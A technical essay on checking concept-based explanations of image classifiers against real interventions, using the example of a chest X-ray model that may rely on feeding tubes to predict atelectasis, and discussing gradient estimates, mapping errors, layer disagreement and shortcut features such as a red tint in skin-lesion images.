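Planting a feature requires training a new model, so it can't show what a model already in use relies on. To test that, an analyst can change the existing model's input or features. If the model uses feeding tubes to predict atelectasis, then removing the tube from an X-ray, or from the features the model computes from the X-ray, should lower the atelectasis logit.

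### Small changes and large ones

A gradient predicts the result of such an intervention by assuming that the slope stays the same all the way. If the features $a$ change by $\delta$ and $F$ is the output, the true effect and the gradient's estimate are

$$\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla F(a)\cdot\delta$$

The two can differ greatly if $F$ has flattened out (saturated). Take the function that turns a single logit into a probability, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose an X-ray has a logit of 5, all of it from the tube, which gives a probability of 0.993. The slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient predicts that removing the tube will lower the probability by 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033. The probability actually falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.493, about 15 times as much.

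The logit itself doesn't saturate at the last feature layer, because moving the features by $-\alpha v$ changes it by exactly $-\alpha\, w_k\cdot v$. Checking a TextCAVs score by moving the last-layer features along the same concept vector therefore computes the same dot product again. To learn anything new, an analyst has to intervene somewhere else, such as at an earlier layer or in the picture, or find the direction of the change in another way.

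### Gradient estimates against real interventions

Most direct comparisons of gradients with interventions come from research on language models. Researchers often use activation patching, which replaces the value of one part of the model with its value on a different input and records how the output changes. Patching every part takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the effects with gradients, a method called attribution patching.

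In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this approach on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's features as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions stand for something a person can name, such as a plural subject. One can measure a direction's effect on the input "The teacher" by setting its strength to the value it has for "The teachers" and recording how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes. Gradient estimates of these effects were accurate for most directions but too low in parts of the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two strengths improved the low estimates considerably.

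Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the error:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks quickly for small changes. The reliability score is the size of the first term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, and a score near 1 or above is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. In the tube example the score is about 2.5. Adding the first term to the gradient estimate raises the predicted fall from 0.033 to 0.115, still far from the actual 0.493. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.489. On Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

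They also found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the intervention. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the individual unit's, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

This correction wouldn't help with the logits of ResNet-50. The network uses ReLUs, so its logits are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The reliability score would therefore be zero even if the intervention crossed many boundaries between linear pieces. For such a network, an analyst would have to take several steps or carry out the intervention itself.

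The gradient's accuracy depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared both methods on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. Changes to directions in the instruction had a negative effect, but the gradient predicted that they would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested.

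Gradients can still be better than the alternatives. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effect of removing single dictionary features much better than a probe (a classifier trained to detect something from the features) did. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes running a few real interventions, learning how the gradient errs on them, and using this to correct the other estimates.

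### Counting what the concepts leave out

The dictionary that Marks and colleagues used doesn't reproduce the model's features perfectly. They write the features $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of direction $v_i$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary misses. This error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep it in the explanation as a separate component and measure its effect like that of any named direction. It turned out to matter, since removing the error terms from the main stream of features that runs through the model severely disrupted its predictions.

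A TextCAVs list has no error term, even though the mapped sentences can't reach most of ResNet-50's feature dimensions. An analyst could measure how much this matters by letting $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the mapped sentences do reach, and splitting the logit:

$$z_k = w_k\cdot Pa + w_k\cdot(a - Pa) + b_k$$

If most of the variation in the atelectasis logit came from the second term, the list would describe only a small part of what the model does, even if the sentences looked sensible.

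Removing named directions can also confirm that a model uses an unexpected feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. A person then marked which of the dictionary features affecting the output were irrelevant to the task, and the researchers removed them. On balanced data, where gender no longer predicted profession, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement between the predictions and gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the classifier's dependence on gender came from the removed features.

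### Moving features towards a text

For image classifiers, Yamauchi and colleagues build both their explanations and their tests on moving the features. Their method, FaithTrace, uses Text-To-Concept's linear aligner to map the classifier's features into CLIP's space as $Wa + b$. It then finds the change in $a$ that most quickly turns the mapped features towards a text. Let $\hat t$ be the text embedding and $\hat u$ the mapped features, both scaled to length 1, and let $s = \hat u\cdot\hat t$ be their similarity. The text-induced direction is

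$$v_t = \frac{W^\top(\hat t - s\,\hat u)}{\lVert Wa + b\rVert}$$

Subtracting $s\,\hat u$ removes the part of the text vector that would lengthen the mapped features without changing their direction. Since $\hat u$ depends on the picture, $v_t$ does too, so FaithTrace can explain a single prediction, which TextCAVs cannot do.

The directional score is the dot product of the gradient and $v_t$, with $v_t$ scaled to length 1. Two AI models write 130 short descriptions of the class and the picture. FaithTrace computes the score for each description and outputs the ones with the highest scores.

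The insertion and deletion curves test larger changes. Yamauchi and colleagues moved the features towards the text (insertion) or away from it (deletion) by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32% of their length. At each step they recorded how much the classifier's confidence rose or fell, defining the confidence as

$$q = \sigma\big(z_c - \max_{j\ne c} z_j\big)$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, so $q$ depends on its lead over the runner-up.

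They compared FaithTrace with three other ways of choosing from the same 130 descriptions. One is to choose at random. Text-To-Concept picks the text most similar to the mapped picture. TEXTER, which Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, finds the six features that contribute most to the prediction, generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly, and picks the text most similar to that picture. These are the results for the top text on ResNet-50, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the curves summed over the six steps:

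| Method | Directional score | Share of scores below zero | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.0002 | 0.0073 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | −0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

FaithTrace's lead in directional score proves very little, because it picks the text with the highest directional score from the same list the other methods use, so none of them could have beaten it on any picture. This would be true even if $W$ were a matrix of random numbers. If the 130 scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

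The curves aren't an independent test either. ResNet-50's logits are linear in these features, so each step changes the logit by the step size times the directional score. The curves add only the effect on competing classes and the flattening of $\sigma$. They also use the same aligner, so if it confused an aquarium with the goldfish in it, "glass aquarium" would get a high directional score and good curves despite the mistake.

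Comparing TEXTER with Text-To-Concept is more informative, since neither method ranks texts by the directional score. TEXTER did better on every measure in the table, which suggests that picking out the features behind the prediction before translating them into words helps.

The random texts had negative scores 85.5% of the time, even though they all came from a list of descriptions written for that class and picture. Perhaps the classifier responds to few of them, but the modality gap could also have pushed most of the scores below zero.

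The effects on confidence are small. FaithTrace's insertion total of 0.0373 equals an average rise of 0.6 percentage points per step. One reason is probably that confidence can't rise much when it is already near 1. On 100 misclassified pictures, where the classifier was presumably less sure, the total was 0.159.

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran a check that can reveal mapping errors. They moved a picture's features a long way in the text-induced direction and generated a new picture whose features approximately matched the result. For "vibrant blue plumage", the new picture showed blue, feather-like structures, so the direction in the classifier's features seems to represent roughly what a person understands by the text. The researchers judged only a few examples, and did so by eye, but the same check would be useful for the feeding tube sentence.

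### Removing the top concepts

A different test deletes the highest-ranked concepts and counts how many predictions change. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the model being explained is CLIP itself, so there is no second image model to map to. The method, EZPC, learns one vector $A_j$ for each of several thousand concept phrases. It scores a picture embedding $v$ against a class name's embedding $t$ as

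$$\sum_j (v\cdot A_j)(t\cdot A_j)$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept. Subtracting the ten largest terms changed the prediction for 16.9% of 5,000 pictures, compared with 1.4% for ten random terms.

Ozdemir and colleagues removed the terms from EZPC's own sum and never intervened on CLIP, so their test does not support their conclusion that CLIP causally uses these concepts. EZPC and CLIP give the same answer for 93% of pictures on the 100 classes in this test, but for only 72% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Subtracting the largest positive terms from EZPC's score also has to lower it, whatever those terms represent.

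The names of the concepts are a further problem, because training starts each $A_j$ at the text embedding of its phrase and then changes it. After training, the average cosine similarity between a vector and its own phrase was 0.65, lower than the average of 0.69 between the embeddings of two different phrases. Training may mostly have changed a component that all the vectors share, which would leave the differences between concepts intact. But some vectors may no longer represent the concepts they are named after. The top concepts for the cardinal, a red songbird, included both "a red head" and "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs.

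### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) rejects deletion tests altogether, partly because nobody knows what value a feature should have when a concept is absent. Researchers usually set the feature to zero. But suppose a feature with a weight of 0.5 averages 3 in X-rays with a tube and 2 in X-rays without one. Removing the tube should lower the logit by 0.5, but setting the feature to zero lowers it by 1.5.

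Their other objection is that the edited features may be unlike those of any real picture, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They cite an earlier study in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it relied on undesirable features on realistic ones.

Instead of deleting anything, Kumar and Ahuja test whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. They study methods that find concepts automatically and give each one an importance. Their surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model, multiplies each concept's strength in a picture by its importance for the class and adds up the products. They then compare the surrogate's class probabilities $\hat p$ with the model's probabilities $p$:

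$$\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

This error is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

A test of the measure started with a perfect explanation, which uses the model's own last-layer weights, and made it increasingly random. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 when the importances were random, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. One older measure still gave a perfect result when the importances were random, because it ignores them. Another older measure gave the perfect explanation an error of 0.865 and the completely random one an error of 0.125.

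They then applied the test to seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects:

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

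Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful, although the measure is strict. If all the surrogate's logits were too small by the same factor, it would still pick the right class every time, but its probabilities would be too even. This may partly explain why ICE had a large error despite matching the top class 98.9% of the time.

The test has a bigger gap for text concepts, because it doesn't check their names. A perfect explanation would still get a perfect result if every concept were given the same wrong name. The test can detect wrong directions and importances, but not a mapping that attaches the wrong sentence to a direction.

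### Searching for the change that flips a prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to give another answer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, generate such explanations from text. Their method, CounTEX, maps a picture's features into CLIP's space with a function $g$, adds a weighted sum of concept directions $d_i$, and maps the result back with a second function $h$:

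$$a' = h\Big(g(a) + \sum_i \omega_i d_i\Big)$$

It adjusts the weights $\omega_i$ until the classifier predicts a chosen target class, with penalties that keep the change small and most weights near zero. It then uses the final weights as the explanation.

Each direction $d_i$ is the difference between two text embeddings, such as "A photo of striped object" minus "A photo of object". The subtraction cancels any offset that all texts share, so a constant modality gap does not affect $d_i$.

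The functions $g$ and $h$ can still introduce mapping errors. For ResNet-50, each function's error on new pictures was about 30% of the typical difference between two pictures of the same class. That is fairly good, but it was measured on ordinary pictures, and Canizales and colleagues found that maps between models can fail on edited features.

To evaluate the explanations, Kim, Oh and colleagues compared them with lists of attributes that distinguish one class from another, such as stripes for zebras. An explanation gets a high AUC if it ranks the target class's attributes above those of the original class. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, CounTEX reached an AUC of 0.73 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.58 for an earlier method that learns concepts from pictures. The earlier method had given "grass" a large weight for a picture of a green apple with no grass in it. But these AUCs measure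 how plausible an explanation is, so a faithful explanation would score worse if the classifier relied on something unexpected.

*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) applies a similar search to chest X-rays. Its method, CoCoX, changes an X-ray's mapped embedding and learns how much each concept has to change for the classifier to switch to the target diagnosis. This gives doctors an explanation in familiar terms. But if mapping error had mixed some of the lung direction into the vector for "nasogastric tube", the search could switch the diagnosis by changing the lung feature and wrongly attribute the switch to the tube.

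A search can also find an effect that real inputs never produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two interventions in language models: replacing the whole state at some point with the state from another input, and changing it only along a learned direction. Replacing the whole state kept 90% of its effect when the researchers froze the attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each word. But the unintended part of the learned direction's effect came largely through changes in those weights. If an attention weight $\alpha$ is close to zero, its underlying score must rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ before the weight becomes large. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of about 7. A learned direction can raise the score that much even if replacing the whole state does not.

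### Painting out the tube

Editing the picture avoids the mapping. Kim, Oh and colleagues did this with a picture of a hippopotamus that a classifier had mistaken for a rhinoceros. CounTEX's explanation called for more "water" and less "field", so they used an image generator to replace the background with water while preserving the animal. The classifier then labelled the picture "hippopotamus". In the training pictures, rhinoceroses mostly stood in fields and hippopotamuses were often in water.

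This supports the explanation, but the test used only one picture and didn't include other backgrounds for comparison. If a desert background had also changed the answer to "hippopotamus", the water wouldn't have been the reason.

For the X-ray model, an analyst could paint out the feeding tube in many X-rays and run the model on both versions. With $x$ for the original and $x'$ for the edited X-ray, the change in the logit is

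$$z_k(x) - z_k(x') = w_k\cdot\big(a(x) - a(x')\big)$$

Computing the left side requires only running the model twice, with no text, mapping or gradient. If this value is large on average and the edits are sound, the model uses tubes, whether or not a radiologist would expect it to.

The right side helps to find the error when the model doesn't use tubes. The average of $a(x) - a(x')$ is a concept vector for tubes made without any text. In the earlier three-axis example, where the tube sentence scored 0.8, this vector would be (0, 1, 0) and the logit would fall by only 0.1. The remaining 0.7 must come from mapping error, including the part amplified by a leftover weight in the gradient. The other model in that example had the same score but did rely on devices, so its logit would fall by 0.8. With real models, the length of a text vector is somewhat arbitrary, so the analyst should check the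 angle between the text vector and the one made without text, as well as comparing their scores.

A poor edit can itself change the model's output. A grey bar over the tube is still shaped like a tube, and the model may respond to it in the same way. Filling the area with realistic texture is better, but may leave a blur that appears in no real X-ray. One control is to paint over a strip of the same size and shape where there is no tube. If removing the tube lowers the logit by 0.5 and the control lowers it by 0.4, the tube itself probably accounts for only about 0.1.

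Image generators can introduce a less obvious error. A generator trained on X-rays in which tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together might also make the lung look healthier when it removes a tube. The logit would then fall even if the model did not use the tube. Restricting the edit to the tube's pixels prevents most of this error, although the generator still has to fill in the lung that the tube covered.

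Adding tubes to X-rays that have none also helps. Adding and removing tubes leave different traces, so if the two edits move the logit by similar amounts in opposite directions, the traces are unlikely to be the cause.

Tubes suit this test because they are separate objects with clear edges. Many other sentences in the ranking describe things an analyst can't easily paint out, such as a mildly enlarged heart. Yamauchi and colleagues raise a related objection to tests that cover part of a picture, which is that hiding a snake's body also hides its scaly texture, so the result can't show which of the two mattered. For a tube, the analyst could try to separate the object from its appearance by replacing it with another bright line of the same width, such as a monitoring wire. If the atelectasis logit stayed the same, the model would be responding to bright lines in general, and "nasogastric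 tube" would be too specific a name for what it uses.

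## Irrelevant concepts in models with no planted feature

Most models that people want explained have no planted feature, so nobody has a full list of the features they rely on. Some turn out to use features that a human wouldn't expect. It is therefore plausible that the ordinary X-ray model really relies on tubes, but we can't tell how likely that is from examples of other models.

### Unexpected features in CLIP

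Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected features in several public versions of CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 30,000 directions on CLIP's final image features. If direction $j$ has strength $a_j$ in a picture, and $y$ is the similarity between the picture and a text, the direction's contribution is roughly

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

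Unlike a TextCAVs score, $R_j$ includes how strongly the direction is present in the picture. Removing the ten highest-ranked directions from each picture lowered the similarity more when directions were ranked by $R_j$ than when they were ranked by how closely they matched the text.

To find unexpected uses, they first recorded how much each direction normally contributes for pictures of a class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched strongly to the class name. If a direction contributed over three standard deviations more than usual, they inspected it by hand. They sorted the failures into four kinds and tested whether a fuller description of the class helped CLIP tell real members from the misleading pictures:

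| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with a fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.135 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 |
| Writing visible in the picture | 21 | +0.068 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.001 |

The 57 spurious correlations may include 50 that earlier researchers had already found, so the method's own yield there could be small.

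About two thirds of the cases come from ambiguous words. In a TextCAVs list, such a case would look like an irrelevant concept even though the target model had behaved normally, because the vision-language model had misinterpreted the phrase. Rewording the concept may be a simple way to check for this. As the last column shows, fuller wording helped with ambiguous words but not with spurious correlations, so if an odd concept keeps its rank under several careful wordings, an ambiguous phrase probably isn't the cause.

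Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image features. These were less robust to spurious correlations than CLIP with text prompts, but handled ambiguity and text in images better. The X-ray model is also a classifier trained on labels, so CLIP's relative robustness gives little reason to expect the X-ray model to be robust.

### A red tint in pictures of skin lesions

In the same study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions, to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. Two of the most influential directions for "not melanoma" represented a red or pink tint in the background. On average, they contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

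The researchers then doubled the red channel in the pictures. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had shifted towards "not melanoma", as expected from the directions. If the edit had only made the pictures harder to read, accuracy should have fallen for both groups.

This is good evidence of a real dependence on redness that nobody planted. It is weaker evidence about the background, because the edit also reddened the lesion. Doubling the red channel is also a large change that pushes any red value above half strength to the maximum, so we can infer little from the 20-point drop about how often ordinary variation in tint causes a mistake.

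To make the classifier less sensitive to the tint, a concept that had looked irrelevant, they estimated the tint's direction by subtracting the average features of pictures with little red from those of pictures with a lot. They then trained a new classifier while adding random amounts of this direction to the features. Reddening the pictures lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original.

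### How often does the background decide?

A few striking examples can make shortcuts seem more common than they are. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) estimates how often CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Its method groups an image's patches into clusters with similar features, blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time, and measures how much the similarity to the predicted class falls. If the clusters that matter overlap mostly with the background, it attributes the mistake to the background.

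On ImageNet, only 9.1% of CLIP's errors were of this kind. Confusion between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, accounted for 46.6%.

CLIP may still use backgrounds often, because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a small bird, from the water around it. They also used an image generator to put objects from 33 classes in front of new backgrounds, and accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. The generator may also have altered the objects, so I would treat 24 points as an upper estimate.

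Their results also show that a drop in accuracy may not come from the suspected cause. An existing benchmark divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is supposed to test unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one, but the background-driven share was almost the same in both, at 6.2% and 7.3%, so most of the gap must have had other causes. Likewise, a model that does worse on X-rays without tubes could be doing so because of some other difference in those patients.

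Yamauchi and colleagues give an example from an ordinary classifier, which labelled a picture of a jay as a little blue heron. The highest-scoring phrase in the text explanation was "wetland habitat". Most training pictures of little blue herons do show wetlands, so the explanation fits the data. But the researchers didn't replace the wetland to see whether the label changed, and a mapping that failed to separate herons from their surroundings could have produced the same phrase.

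### Rulers and blood vessels in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson's thesis gives a less clear-cut medical example. He trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish melanomas from benign lesions, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. He then used labelled images to build concept vectors for clinical signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, and for three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler next to the lesion.

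The ruler vectors detected rulers well, with at least 80% accuracy. But the TCAV score at one layer suggested that a ruler makes "melanoma" more likely, and the score at a later layer suggested the opposite. The vectors at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no reason to trust one over the other. Nicolson concludes that nothing definite can be said about rulers.

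The clinical signs had the opposite problem. Their scores mostly agreed across layers and looked sensible, with irregular structures counting towards melanoma as a dermatologist would expect. But the vectors were poor. With random comparison pictures, they detected their concepts only 50–65% of the time. Using comparison pictures without the sign raised this to 60–75%, but then all five pairs of opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks, had positive cosine similarities, from 0.07 to 0.13. Nicolson therefore doesn't trust the scores.

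There may be a simpler reason for these similarities than the shared comparison pictures that he suspects. "Regular streaks" minus "no streaks" and "irregular streaks" minus "no streaks" both contain the direction for having streaks at all. If $\mu$ stands for average features, subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part:

$$(\mu_{\text{regular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}) - (\mu_{\text{irregular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}) = \mu_{\text{regular}} - \mu_{\text{irregular}}$$

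An analyst who wants to know about regularity should therefore compare regular streaks with irregular ones directly.

### Why layers disagree

The contradictory scores for the ruler need not come from noise. Nicolson proves that concept vectors at two layers generally can't have the same effect on a model. Let $f$ be the function that computes the later layer's features from the earlier layer's features $a$. He calls a vector $v_1$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ at the later one consistent if, for every $a$,

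$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ removes the constant $v_2$ and leaves

$$f'(a + v_1) = f'(a)$$

So the slope of $f$ must repeat every time the features move by $v_1$. This is possible only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function with period $v_1$, and there is no reason why a trained network should have this form.

Even a single ReLU violates the condition. Adding 2 to the input raises the output by 2 when the input is 3, by 1 when it is −1, and not at all when it is −5, so no single $v_2$ can describe all three cases.

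The definition requires exact equality for every possible input, so two vectors could fail it while being nearly equivalent on real pictures. Nicolson therefore also measured how far the two sides differ for "striped" in a ResNet-50. Even a vector he optimised to minimise the difference left some error. Ordinary concept vectors had more error than the optimised vector but less than random ones, so the layers seem to share part of the concept.

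Sensitivity scores depend only on tiny steps, for which the relation between layers is simpler. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ for picture $i$, and $G$ the gradient at the later layer. By the chain rule, the score at the earlier layer is

$$(J_i^\top G)\cdot v_1 = G\cdot(J_i v_1)$$

Moving $v_1$ forward with $J_i$ would give the same score at both layers. The ruler's scores have opposite signs, so the vector trained at the later layer differs from the one $J_i$ produces from $v_1$. Both trained vectors detected rulers well, but they moved the features in different ways.

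TCAV scores can differ widely between layers. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured them at many layers of three ImageNet networks. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the average score was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across layers, and at one layer every concept they tried scored high for zebras. The standard deviation was much smaller in a ResNet-50, at 0.06. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the best layer depends on the concept, and that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

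He and colleagues deal with the disagreement by merging the vectors from all layers into one and converting it back for each layer. This made the scores more consistent but not clearly more accurate. The standard deviation for "dotted" in GoogLeNet fell from 0.218 to 0.019, but they trained the merging step to minimise this spread, and a method that gave every concept the same score at every layer would reduce it to zero. They name "zigzagged" as an irrelevant concept for zebras, yet in the ResNet-50 it ended up with the same average score as "striped", 0.597.

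### Nicolson's two proposed experiments

At the end of his thesis, Nicolson proposes two experiments to find out why TextCAVs lists contain irrelevant concepts. The first would reduce gradient noise by moving to earlier layers, where each picture has its own gradient, and averaging the gradients over many pictures of the class. The second would reduce mapping error by replacing the linear mappings with small non-linear networks. He argues that if both worked, the only cause left unaddressed would be the model's use of unexpected features.

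Nobody seems to have published results from either experiment. TEXTER and FaithTrace, the later text-explanation methods from Yamauchi and colleagues, both still use a linear mapping with a constant offset.

The averaging experiment has a problem that follows from the chain rule. The average gradient over $N$ pictures is

$$\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top G = \bar J^\top G$$

where $\bar J$ is the average of the matrices $J_i$. Averaging smooths out the differences between the $J_i$. But TextCAVs has no such differences at the last layer, where $G$ is a fixed row of weights, so the experiment would mostly remove noise that it had introduced itself. Any leftover weights in $G$ are part of every term in the sum, and more pictures don't average them away.

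The list could still improve if a concept vector happens to be more accurate at an earlier layer. In the earlier three-axis example, the gradient was (1, 0.1, 0.8) and errors raised the tube sentence's score from 0.1 to 0.8. Suppose that a small step along the tube vector at an earlier layer moves the last layer's features by (0, 1, 0) times the step size. The score is then 0.1, which is correct. An analyst might conclude that averaging had removed gradient noise, but the leftover weight of 0.8 is still there and only the concept vector has changed.

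Earlier layers also make the mapping harder to learn. For a 256 × 256 X-ray, the third of ResNet-50's four main blocks outputs a 16 × 16 grid with 1,024 features at each position, or 262,144 numbers. A sentence embedding from a model like CLIP has 512 numbers, and a sentence such as "Nasogastric tube in place" doesn't indicate where in the grid the tube is. Using an earlier layer to reduce gradient noise may therefore increase mapping error.

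A cleaner version would fix the layer and the mapping and vary only the number of pictures, say from 1 to 10 to 100. If the tube sentence dropped down the list as the number grew, variation between the pictures' gradients would have caused its high rank. If it stayed at the top, the analyst could rule out that cause for that layer.

### Would a more flexible mapping help?

With enough data, a non-linear mapping should fit X-rays at least as well as a linear one. It is less clear whether it would fit sentences better, because the modality gap puts them outside the region covered by the image pairs the mapping learns from. I don't know of an experiment that settles this, but a small example shows what could go wrong.

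Suppose that both feature spaces have two dimensions and that a flexible mapping learns to turn each coordinate $x$ into

$$x + 0.05\,x^3$$

For images, whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the extra term never exceeds 0.05, so this is nearly the same as the linear mapping $x \mapsto x$. Now take two concepts that would sit at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4) if they were images, and let the modality gap shift all sentences by (0, 3). With a gradient of (1, 1), the scores are:

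| Mapping | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no gap | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Linear, with gap | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Non-linear, no gap | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Non-linear, with gap | 4.86 | 5.37 |

The gap doesn't change the order under the linear mapping, but the non-linear mapping reverses it because it stretches the shifted coordinate by an amount that depends on the concept. A flexible mapping can therefore let the gap change the order. Subtracting the average text embedding before mapping would partly prevent this.

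The cycle loss does use sentences, but it constrains two flexible networks even less than two linear mappings. A better fit on held-out X-rays would therefore be weak evidence of better concept vectors. A more useful test would take concepts with labelled images and check whether the text vector from the non-linear mapping is closer to the vector from those images than the text vector from the linear mapping is.

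### What would be left over

Even if both experiments worked as Nicolson hopes, the concepts that remained on the list would not all be features that the model uses. Some would remain because the experiments would only reduce the two errors. Others could come from an ambiguous sentence, from an entangled concept that the vision-language model can't separate from the disease, or from a suppressor variable, which the model uses even though the variable doesn't predict the disease.

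The number of irrelevant sentences is also a poor measure of success. The analyst might see a tidier list if the new mapping moved every sentence about tubes closer to the direction for collapsed lungs, or if it moved tube sentences off a list where they belonged. Showing that a model really uses a feature requires separate positive evidence, which is fairly easy to collect for tubes.

### Thirteen sentences about devices

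Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis (a collapsed lung) from Nicolson and colleagues' ordinary X-ray model, 22 seemed unrelated to the condition and 13 were about support devices. At least nine of the unrelated sentences were therefore about something else. The true number is probably higher, because a sentence about a device can also count as relevant. For example, the second sentence on the list mentions both atelectasis and a pigtail catheter (a thin drain, here in the space around the lung).

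An analyst should count how many of the 5,000 candidate sentences mention devices before blaming the model or the method. Nicolson and colleagues don't report this number. If a quarter of the sentences do, a random selection of 50 would contain 12 or 13, and there is nothing to explain. If only a tenth do, it would contain about five, and 13 would be well above chance. Near-duplicates complicate the count because ten versions of "tube in standard position" have similar vectors and will tend to move up or down the ranking together.

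The effect of the wording is almost as easy to check. The biased model's list included "Nasogastric tube has been placed that extends well into the stomach", which describes much the same finding as the ordinary model's top sentence but without the word "hemidiaphragm". If this sentence ranks far lower for the ordinary model, the reference to the diaphragm probably explains much of the top sentence's score.

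#### Comparing X-rays with and without devices

The next step doesn't require text, because the dataset already has the support-device label that Nicolson and colleagues used to build their biased training set. The obvious test, comparing how well the model detects atelectasis in patients with and without devices, can miss a shortcut completely.

Suppose that the model's evidence from the lung varies with a standard deviation of 1 and is 0.8 higher on average in patients with atelectasis. Suppose also that a device of any kind adds 0.5 to the logit. The AUC then depends on which patients one compares:

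| Patients with atelectasis | Patients without atelectasis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Device | 0.71 |
| No device | No device | 0.71 |
| Device | No device | 0.82 |
| No device | Device | 0.58 |

Within each group, every patient gets the same bonus, so their order doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.71. The shortcut affects the AUC only when patients from different groups are compared. A model that ignored devices would score 0.71 in all four rows if the two groups' lungs were otherwise alike.

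A more direct measure is how much higher the average atelectasis logit is for X-rays with devices than for those without, among patients who don't have atelectasis. This restriction keeps the disease from causing a difference. With 300 X-rays in each group and a logit standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.12, so the test would detect a difference of 0.5 but could miss one of 0.1.

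Training a device vector on labelled images sounds like a separate test, but at the last layer it can be the same one. If the vector is the difference between the two groups' average features, $\bar a_D - \bar a_0$, its sensitivity score is

$$w_k\cdot(\bar a_D - \bar a_0) = \bar z_D - \bar z_0$$

which is exactly the difference between the average logits. The two results can't confirm each other. The vector adds information only through its direction, because an analyst can compare it with the text vectors. If it has a small angle to them, the mapping has probably placed the device sentences about right. The label covers everything from feeding tubes to pacemakers, though, so a fair comparison would need separate vectors for at least the most common devices.

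#### What each result would mean

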